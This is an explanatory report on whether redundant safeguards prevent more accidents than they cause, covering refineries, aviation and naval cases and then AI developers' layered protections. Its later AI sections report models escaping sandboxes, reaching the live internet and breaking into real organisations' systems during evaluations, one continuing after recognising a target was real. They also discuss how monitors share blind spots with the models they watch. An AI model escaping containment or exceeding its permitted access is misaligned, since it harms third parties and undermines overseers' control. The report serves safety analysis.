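It is difficult to give checkers individual feedback when nobody knows which faults they have missed. Airports therefore insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, and can count how many each screener finds. The images also make threats less rare, which helps screeners notice them.

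## Whether redundancy prevents more accidents than it causes

Two parts or two people usually do better than one, even when they share weaknesses or the people put in slightly less effort. But Perrow argued that a backup can also start an accident, so answering him requires comparing the accidents that backups cause with those they prevent. The closest statistical work is on American oil refineries, and it measures complexity and coupling rather than the number of backups.

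### Oil refineries

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University wrote in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests of Perrow's theory since 1984. Refineries suit such a test because they do similar work with similar materials and have leaks and fires often enough to count. Leveson and colleagues argue that risks are comparable only between systems with similar hazards, and refineries meet that condition. If the hazards differed, a comparison of accidents would reflect those differences more than differences in complexity.

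The engineer John Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, knew of only one earlier attempt to measure Perrow's concepts, which was Wolf's. Sammarco's doctoral dissertation explains how Wolf did it for 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processes linked by pipes. The pipes meet at nodes, where operators monitor and control such things as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf's index of complexity is the greatest number of different states the refinery could be in:

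C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of states that parameter *k* can take at node *j* of process *i*, and ∏ means that these numbers are multiplied together. If flow, pressure and temperature can each be low, normal or high, one node has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such nodes together have 729, and three have 19,683.

Wolf classed continuous manufacturing processes as tightly coupled because their steps follow a fixed order and leave little slack. He classed batch and semi-continuous processes as less tightly coupled because they allow more freedom over timing and order. He then counted fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous materials. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more of these accidents, as Perrow's theory predicts.

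In 2007 Wolf and Sampson reported evidence that complexity and tight coupling interact, meaning that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose a simple, loosely coupled refinery has two releases a year, and complexity or tight coupling alone would add one. A refinery with both would have four if the effects added up, and more than four if they interacted. This is a closer test of Perrow's theory than a link with either property alone, because he thought the danger came from having both.

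These results support Perrow, but Wolf's index, which gives Perrow's loosely defined terms a measurable form, measures something slightly different from what Perrow described. It counts possible states rather than interactions, so two nodes that never affect each other still have 729 states between them. Every extra process also multiplies the index, so a refinery that scores as complex is usually a large one, with more pipes and valves that can leak. One would expect more releases from it whether or not its parts interacted in unexpected ways. Perrow's distinctive prediction was about system accidents, and a release from one corroded pipe is a component failure.

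The refinery studies provide even less evidence about redundancy. A backup pump with its own monitored node would multiply the index by 27 in the example above, but so would a new node on an ordinary production line. Two refineries could therefore have the same index even if one had many backups and the other had few. The accident counts also leave out every release that a backup stopped.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one this strong in about 1 of 100 such studies. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A company that pays for spare storage or extra staff can gain more time to respond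 to trouble. This fits the Berkeley group's view that spare capacity makes an organisation safer, although better-funded refineries may also have newer equipment and better maintenance.

Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system harder for its operators to understand. He asked 32 people to run a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This supports Perrow's account of why operators become confused, but it does not show how often this confusion causes accidents, or how often a backup would have prevented one.

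### Harmful, absent or degraded

Accident reports can show what backups did in particular cases, but a failed backup is not necessarily evidence that redundancy causes accidents. A backup was harmful if the accident would not have happened without it, absent if it was never provided or had been removed, and degraded if it existed but worked badly. Absent and degraded backups are reasons to add backups or maintain them better. A degraded backup can still do harm if people take a risk because they trust it, as the managers who launched Challenger did.

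In January 2000, a northbound train in Norway left a station on a single-track line and collided with a southbound train at Åsta, killing 19 people. The line had no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal, and the traffic control centre had no effective way to contact the crews. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF concluded that the problem was a lack of adequate defences, not defences that made the railway hard to understand.

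The blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform in the North Sea in November 2004 is closer to what Perrow feared. Gas escaped from a damaged well and rose through the sea around the platform, which had 261 people on board. To regain control of the well, the crew needed main power to force heavy drilling mud into it. But they had shut the power down because it could ignite the gas, and a supply vessel could not bring more mud because it could ignite the gas too. The shutdown, a precaution against explosion, had disabled the means of stopping the leak, but it may still have done more good than harm, since leaving the power on could have blown up the platform.

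### The Überlingen collision

Air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's main examples of reliability. On the night of 1 July 2002, two of its safeguards gave opposite instructions. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both and was also using another workstation to guide a late arrival.

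The controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision warning systems on the two aircraft, which exchange radio signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the 757's crew obeyed the warning system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

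At Überlingen, either safeguard would probably have been enough without the other. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would have received only the warning system's order to climb. If neither aircraft had carried a warning system, the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The Tupolev had lost about 1,000 feet when they collided, so it would probably have passed underneath. The collision is therefore strong evidence that adding a working safeguard can cause an accident.

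Other backups were absent or degraded. A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar and telephone systems had disabled the visual warning on the controller's screen and the main telephone line, and the reserve line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the aircraft converging and repeatedly tried and failed to call Zurich. If any of these backups had worked, the controller might have separated the aircraft before the onboard systems issued an order.

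Germany's accident investigation bureau reported in 2004 that the international rules for using the warning systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and a warning system's, so the danger was known 17 months before Überlingen. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the warning system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

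This rule is a simple answer to the problem of managing backups that Downer describes, setting in advance which safeguard prevails when two disagree. If pilots follow it, it removes most of the danger of combining the safeguards while keeping both. It also weakens Perrow's claim that such interactions are impossible to foresee, although the slow response to the Japanese near miss supports Sagan's doubts about how well organisations learn.

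### What airborne warnings prevent

To judge the warning system as a whole, safety analysts estimate its risk ratio, the number of collisions expected with the system divided by the number expected without it. The first number includes both the collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes. Suppose that 100 collisions would occur if no aircraft had the system. If the system prevents 82 of them, fails to prevent 18 and causes two new ones, there are 20 collisions and the risk ratio is 0.2. The system then prevents 41 collisions for each one it causes.

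Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, has estimated that the system reduces the risk of a mid-air collision in European airspace by a factor of roughly five. Such estimates come largely from simulated encounters between aircraft, so they depend on assumptions about how aircraft meet and how often pilots follow the system's instructions. But accidents like Überlingen would outweigh the benefit only if the estimate were badly wrong.

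Accidents without a working warning system also suggest that this backup prevents more harm than it causes. In November 1996, two large aircraft without one collided near Charkhi Dadri in India, killing 349 people. In September 2006, a business jet and an airliner collided at 37,000 feet over Brazil, and all 154 people on the airliner died. Both aircraft had the equipment, but the business jet's transponder, which sends the signals the system needs, had stopped transmitting. Each of these accidents killed more people than the one in which the warning system did harm.

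The American record is also encouraging but harder to interpret. At least five American jet airliners were involved in fatal mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1978. After a Mexican airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry the warning system. American jet airliners then had no fatal mid-air collision until January 2025. Better radar and stricter airspace rules account for part of the improvement, since these collisions had already become rarer before airlines installed the system.

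### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026) chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, and presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The board found problems with almost every safeguard that might have kept the aircraft apart.

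| Safeguard | What happened | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separation built into the routes | A helicopter route passed beneath the jet's approach path without a guaranteed gap | Absent |
| A separate helicopter controller | One controller handled both helicopters and airliners | Absent |
| The assistant controller | She was writing down helicopter details when the conflict alert sounded | Degraded |
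| The supervisor | He did not recognise the growing traffic or the developing conflict | Degraded |
| The helicopter crew's lookout | The crew reported the jet in sight but did not avoid it | Degraded |
| The tower's conflict alert | It sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, and the controller then gave no standard safety alert | Degraded |
| The jet's collision warning system | It worked as designed but could not order a manoeuvre at that low altitude | Degraded |

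The NTSB found that the tower had enough staff that night to give the helicopters their own controller, but the supervisor kept the two jobs combined. The controller had earlier felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft, and was responsible for 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. With the jobs separated, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and the other five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter might then have received an earlier and more useful warning, though nobody can know what a second controller would have noticed.

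Some controllers told the investigators that they preferred to combine the jobs because they thought it gave them a better picture of the traffic and spared them the work of coordinating with a colleague. This is a practical example of Perrow's objection, since a second controller adds connections as well as attention. Controllers also said that a second controller reduced radio congestion and provided another pair of eyes. Combining the jobs may work better in light traffic, when one person can follow everything, and separating them may work better when the tower is busy. The tower's rules allowed the supervisor to switch between the two arrangements, much as authority shifts with the tempo on an aircraft carrier, but he did not recognise that the tempo had changed.

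The traffic that overloaded the controller also overloaded one of his human backups, the assistant, who had to monitor both radio frequencies when the jobs were combined. In the two minutes before the collision, the controller exchanged 29 transmissions with aircraft. The board thought the assistant should have watched the sky and written the notes later. The supervisor, another backup, was less alert, which the board attributed to complacency and to his having worked in the tower for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. The controllers' union rules limited how long they could work without a break, but those limits did not cover supervisors.

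Radio failures made the remaining safeguards less useful. The controller first warned the helicopter crew about two minutes before the collision, but interference prevented them from hearing that the jet was "circling" to another runway. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked most of the instruction. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), using separate frequencies for helicopters and aeroplanes further increased the risk.

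The best evidence for Sagan is the controllers' frequent reliance on visual separation, in which pilots say they can see another aircraft and promise to avoid it. The method had worked so often that, in the board's view, the controller probably felt comfortable dividing his attention once the helicopter's crew had accepted responsibility. This resembles overcompensation, but visual separation had also replaced a fixed distance between the aircraft, so the tower was using one weak safeguard where it could have used two. Removing the other safeguards in the table would not have kept the aircraft apart.

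The collision also shows how much air traffic control's good safety record depends on loose coupling. Leveson and colleagues had credited this record partly to reserving different parts of the sky for different kinds of traffic. The helicopter route and the approach path near Washington were not separated in this way, and there were only seconds to correct a mistake.

The altitude limit on the jet's warning system reflects a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Close to the ground, an unnecessary order to descend could cause a crash, and aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other without danger. The NTSB found that newer equipment able to receive the position reports that other aircraft broadcast could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, almost three times as early as the tower's alert.

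In its preliminary report of March 2025, the NTSB counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed to act on the data and on repeated warnings. Learning from near misses is one of the practices that high reliability theorists credit for safety, but the FAA, which they had used as a model, did not do it here.

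### The US Navy's record

Naval aviation became much safer during the second half of the twentieth century. The Navy calls its most serious accidents Class A mishaps, which include those that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause damage above a set cost. In 1954 accidents destroyed 776 naval aircraft. The rate of major accidents fell from more than 50 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s to between two and three by the mid-1990s, and it has generally stayed in the low single figures since.

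The improvement shows that a dangerous organisation can become many times safer, but not how much of the gain came from backups. During the same decades, the Navy standardised its procedures, improved pilot training and bought more reliable aircraft. It also angled the landing decks of its carriers, which added no backup parts but let an aircraft that missed the cables take off again instead of running into those parked ahead. The figures cover all naval flying, including flights from land, so they are only a rough guide to safety on carriers.

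The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman lost three fighters in less than five months while fighting the Houthi movement in and around the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigations of the losses in December 2025. Nobody died, and four aviators survived because of their ejection seats, which are a backup for the whole aircraft.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was protecting the carrier, mistook one of the carrier's own fighters for an enemy missile and shot it down. The Navy criticised the cruiser for training too little with the rest of the group and its crew for not challenging a bad decision forcefully enough. The people and equipment that should have identified the aircraft were a degraded backup. But the cruiser's missiles were also an extra layer of defence for the carrier, and without them the fighter would not have been lost. Like Sagan's guard who attacks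 the site, the cruiser damaged what it was there to protect. Judging whether it did net harm would require estimating how many real missiles it stopped or would have stopped.

On 28 April 2025, sailors were towing a fighter in the carrier's hangar when the ship turned sharply to avoid an attack. The fighter and its tow tractor slid into the sea. The Navy blamed brake failure on the aircraft and poor communication between the bridge and the people moving aircraft. A reliable warning from the bridge would have been a backup for the brakes, but the ship failed to provide one. The official rate of flight mishaps would not include this loss because the aircraft was not preparing to fly.

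The loss on 6 May 2025 involved the arresting gear, whose operation had given the Berkeley group its best evidence for cross-checking. A fighter caught a cable on landing, but the gear failed to stop it and the aircraft went over the side. Investigators blamed poor maintenance and also mentioned understaffing and the pace of operations. A dozen listeners can catch a wrong weight setting but not a badly fitted part below deck. The ship's other cables didn't help either, because they are backups for a hook that misses. An aircraft that has already caught a cable may be too slow to fly when the cable gives way.

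Maintenance inspections should have found the fault in the arresting gear, so the relevant backup was degraded. None of this suggests that the gear had too many checks. The three losses also provide some of the wartime evidence that Leveson and colleagues lacked when they argued that combat would make carriers less safe. A single deployment cannot show how much less safe combat makes them, but two of the investigations describe the kind of weakness the Berkeley group had warned about, in which people have too little training or time to keep the backups useful.

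### Why prevented accidents go uncounted

A successful backup leaves much less evidence than a failed one. After two aircraft collide, investigators spend a year reconstructing what every safeguard did, but nobody writes a report when a controller notices a conflict early and turns one aircraft away. A collection of accident investigations will therefore make backups look worse than they are.

Suppose a system gets into danger 100 times and would have an accident each time without a backup. The backup prevents 99 of these accidents, fails to prevent one, and causes another by acting when it should not. The accident files will contain only the last two cases, so someone who read only those files would conclude that the backup was useless or dangerous, although it had reduced the number of accidents from 100 to two.

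Counting every activation of a backup as a prevented accident would overstate its benefit. Many aircraft that receive a collision warning would have missed each other anyway. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the warning, which is why studies of airborne systems rely on simulated encounters. Some harms also go unrecorded, such as a false alarm that distracts a controller without causing an accident, or the hours that mechanics spend on spare equipment instead of other work.

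The rate of rare disasters is hard to estimate, even when investigators understand each one thoroughly. If accidents happen independently and a system has had one in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 accidents per period. The upper figure is more than 200 times the lower. The Überlingen accident therefore shows that conflicting safeguards can cause a collision, but it is little evidence of how often they will.

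Accidents also cluster by chance. Suppose each of 11 aircraft carriers loses an average of one aircraft every two years, with each loss independent of the others. The chance that a particular ship loses at least three in a particular five-month period is about one in 780. But 20 years can be divided into 48 such periods, or 528 across the 11 ships, and the chance that at least one of these contains three or more losses is about even. The Truman's losses may well reflect the strain of combat, but picking out a ship after its accidents makes the cluster look more surprising than it is.

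Near misses are a better guide to rates because there are more of them. The 85 close encounters near Washington occurred during about 944,000 commercial flights to or from the airport, about one in every 11,000. If they were independent, the 95% range for the expected number would be about 68 to 105, much narrower in proportion than the range for a single accident. The collision rate can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on how many close encounters end in a collision. But counting close encounters would have allowed the aviation authorities to see whether a change to the route or the tower's staffing was making them rarer, without waiting for a collision.

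## Whether AI developers' safeguards back one another up

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted redundancy as a safety principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". OpenAI borrowed the approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, and wants enough layers that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. As with aircraft engines, the amount of protection depends on whether the layers fail independently.

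### The layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's protections into four layers. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing confines the model to an isolated environment, so it can do little harm if it misbehaves. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring checks the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts limits on a model's capabilities and controls on who may use it as safeguards.

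During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the model may need access to the internet and to the company's messages and code when employees start using it for practical work. That access weakens the model's isolation, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

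This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the four layers are not four backups. If a company sandboxes a model because it can't yet trust the model's training, it can't also count that training as a full substitute for the sandbox. The layers are redundant only to the extent that one could prevent the harm if another failed completely.

People provide a further check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear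 power.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have several senior people review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training. Like a rule that lets either of two inspectors stop a launch, this should let few dangerous runs through if the reviewers judge independently. But they would all read the same safety case, so an error in it could mislead them all. The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, so that safety does not depend on someone responding.

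### How the monitoring stages combine

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). These pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

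Adding stages to a monitoring system can let more dangers through. If the later stages see only what the first one flags, they cannot catch what it misses, and they may dismiss real dangers that it caught, just as a launch goes ahead unless both of two inspectors object. The later stages do remove false alarms, which would otherwise overwhelm the people on call. Much therefore depends on the first stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends monitoring with high recall, meaning that it misses few real problems.

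Monitoring did back up isolation in September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

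OpenAI also ran the new system on the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after the July attack, so it already knew what that kind of failure looked like.

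Neither result shows how often the monitoring works. A monitor that catches only half of escapes will still produce some impressive detections, and the company may never learn about the escapes it missed. A monitor's own records can therefore make it look better than it is, unlike accident files, which make most backups look worse than they are.

### Three incidents with one cause

The clearest example of safeguards failing together comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into real organisations' systems in six of those runs.

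The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. All six runs used an environment from a contractor called Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access.

The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model:

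| Model | What it did | What happened when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and reached a database of several hundred rows | It recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | It considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation |
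| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Anthropic had run these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The remaining safeguards were isolation and the models' own safety training. The two companies' mistaken belief that the test environment had no outside connection weakened both, even though they work in entirely different ways and might have been expected to fail separately. The open connection let the models reach outside the test environment, and the false statement that there was no connection gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

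Safety training still gave some protection, because the research model stopped without being told to. But it stopped only after it had broken into a real system. It was also the newest of the three models, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison and cannot show that newer models behave better.

The failed isolation also went unnoticed from April, when the earliest incidents happened, until 24 July, when Anthropic identified all three. The two affected organisations it had reached had not detected anything either. Like an aircraft's backup part that has failed without anyone knowing, the barrier gave no protection while the testers still relied on it. Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have revealed the problem sooner.

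Isolation was degraded in the tests, and the classifiers and live monitoring were absent, so none of this suggests that the tests had too many safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what these models did. That is plausible, particularly because the attacks used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, but the incidents did not test it.

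It matters whether such incidents at different developers share a cause. If several companies depend on one contractor's environment, a single mistake can defeat safeguards at all of them. If each company made its own mistake, changing contractors would not solve the problem. Anthropic's account establishes that its own three incidents shared a cause. Anthropic points out that the attack on Hugging Face had a different one. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown software vulnerability, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

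### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to check other language models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that this will let its safeguards improve as the models improve. Human reviewers could never read everything that thousands of AI agents produce, so developers have to automate some of the checking. But if one company's models do this work, the monitors and the security systems may share a weakness with the model they are meant to contain.

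Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They took two large collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face and one from Stanford University's Helm project, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer far more often than they would have if they had picked wrong answers at random.

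| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Expected agreement when both are wrong, if they choose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |

Using a model from another company reduces shared errors only modestly. In the Helm data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models agreeing more often. By the study's statistical estimate, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time when both were wrong. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about seven points to the agreement rate, and sharing a basic architecture added about eight.

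Suppose one model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a second model, acting as judge, would get half of those wrong too. The judge approves any answer that matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge approves wrong answers to 3% of all questions. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would agree on only a third, and the judge would approve wrong answers to 1.7% of all questions. The judge catches most of the errors in both cases, but it misses nearly twice as many in the first.

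However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than if they picked at random. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes. The overlap is probably real, but it may be smaller than 60% suggests.

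Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for how accurate the models are. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they erred independently and picked wrong answers at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Independent models would score zero, and the maximum is one. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

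Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge 39 others' written answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

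The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, developers will rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become less independent. However, both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on exam-style questions, not on monitoring for intrusions or attempts to steal data. They are good evidence that an AI checker is not automatically independent, but they don't show how often a real monitor would miss what another model had done.

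Similarity can even be useful when testing containment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. A tester that resembles the contained model is likely to find the same ways out. Since a similar monitor is also likely to overlook the same mistakes, a company might reasonably use its own models to test a sandbox and a different kind of checker to watch what happens inside.

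### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Alignment itself may look like several layers of protection, because developers can combine different training methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these methods would fail under the same conditions.

They compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. A second method replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that are linked to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The table summarises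 the paper's reasoning about these four methods.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or weaker performance | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Safe | May fail |
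| AI systems collude | Safe | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Human feedback and AI feedback share five weaknesses. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, has the same weaknesses as AI feedback. Dung and Mai say the weaknesses overlap because all three methods fit into the standard way of building language models. A developer that uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

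Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could make both fail. Dung and Mai consider this combination promising, but nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Their two most distinctive methods are the most expensive. One is to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and the other is to have people break every difficult task into simpler ones. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for either while they fear falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

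Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. Two methods that could both fail under some condition will not necessarily fail together, and the table gives no probabilities. The table also leaves out monitoring and access controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently from the methods it covers. Their results are a reason to count similar training methods as roughly one layer, but not to dismiss the other layers.

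### What independence would require

A developer that wanted more independent checks could start by using a monitor from a different model family. The error studies suggest that using another company's model is not enough, because the two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. The developer would have to measure which mistakes the models share and choose a monitor whose mistakes differ from those of its own model, even if that monitor is slightly less accurate overall. It might also have to show a competitor's model the activity of its own unreleased systems, which few companies would welcome.

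Checks that use different information may be easier to arrange. An escape could be revealed in different ways by a detector that reads a model's internal activity, a reviewer that reads its written reasoning and a log of network connections. The log is especially useful because it does not depend on any model's judgement. Unlike a pump or an engine, a capable model may also recognise its safeguards and change its behaviour in response.

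A safeguard should also be checked by someone who did not set it up. At Anthropic, someone who had no part in preparing the tests could have tried to reach the internet from inside the environment before the first run. This check would have taken little effort and would not have relied on what either company believed about the configuration.

Using several suppliers would stop one contractor's mistake from affecting every test, but each new contractor is also another organisation with which a misunderstanding can arise, as happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Perrow's objection applies here too, since an extra supplier adds connections as well as protection. Extra monitoring has a more obvious drawback, because it requires more computing. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, not including any second, independent monitor.

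Developers could measure how independent their safeguards are. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards individually and together, and comparing the two sets of results would show how far the safeguards' failures overlap. Developers could also plant intrusions, as researchers might plant faults for inspectors, and count how many get past both of two monitors. Such a test covers only the kinds of intrusion that somebody has thought to plant, so developers would need to keep adding new ones from real incidents and outside testers.

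## Whether AI developers resemble high reliability organizations

Safeguards also depend on the organisation that runs them. Researchers were applying the two theories to AI several years before the incidents of 2026, and those incidents give some evidence about which theory better describes AI developers.

### Earlier applications to AI

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that because every AI system is deployed by some human organisation, the people and the AI must together work as a high reliability organisation in high-risk uses. He expected AI to magnify human faults, as a weapon lets an angry man hurt more people than he could with his fists. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, was more concerned with the pace of deployment. A technology that spreads quickly, or that companies use under competitive pressure,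 can upset rules that used to work, and people must then balance caution against performance before they know what is safe.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence accidents waiting to happen?*, applied Perrow's dimensions of complexity and coupling to AI. They considered AI systems already highly complex and expected coupling to tighten as different algorithms began to interact directly, so they concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen. No safety record could disprove that conclusion, but the proposed mechanism is easier to check because researchers can observe whether AI systems interact in ways nobody planned.

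Other writers drew on both schools. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of high reliability organisations as ones that run very hazardous systems "at high capacity with very low risk". A developer that stayed safe only by keeping its models switched off would not meet that definition. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines the two theories using the idea of "practical drift", people's gradual departure from safe practice. High reliability organisations limit this drift, but a normal accident can follow if their good practices break down.

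*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that AI safety researchers adopt similar habits, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. It argues that extreme rigour can prevent disasters, as it has in nuclear plants and air traffic control. But staff in those organisations also understood their technology well, so their success does not show that the same habits would work as well in an AI laboratory.

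### The attack on Hugging Face

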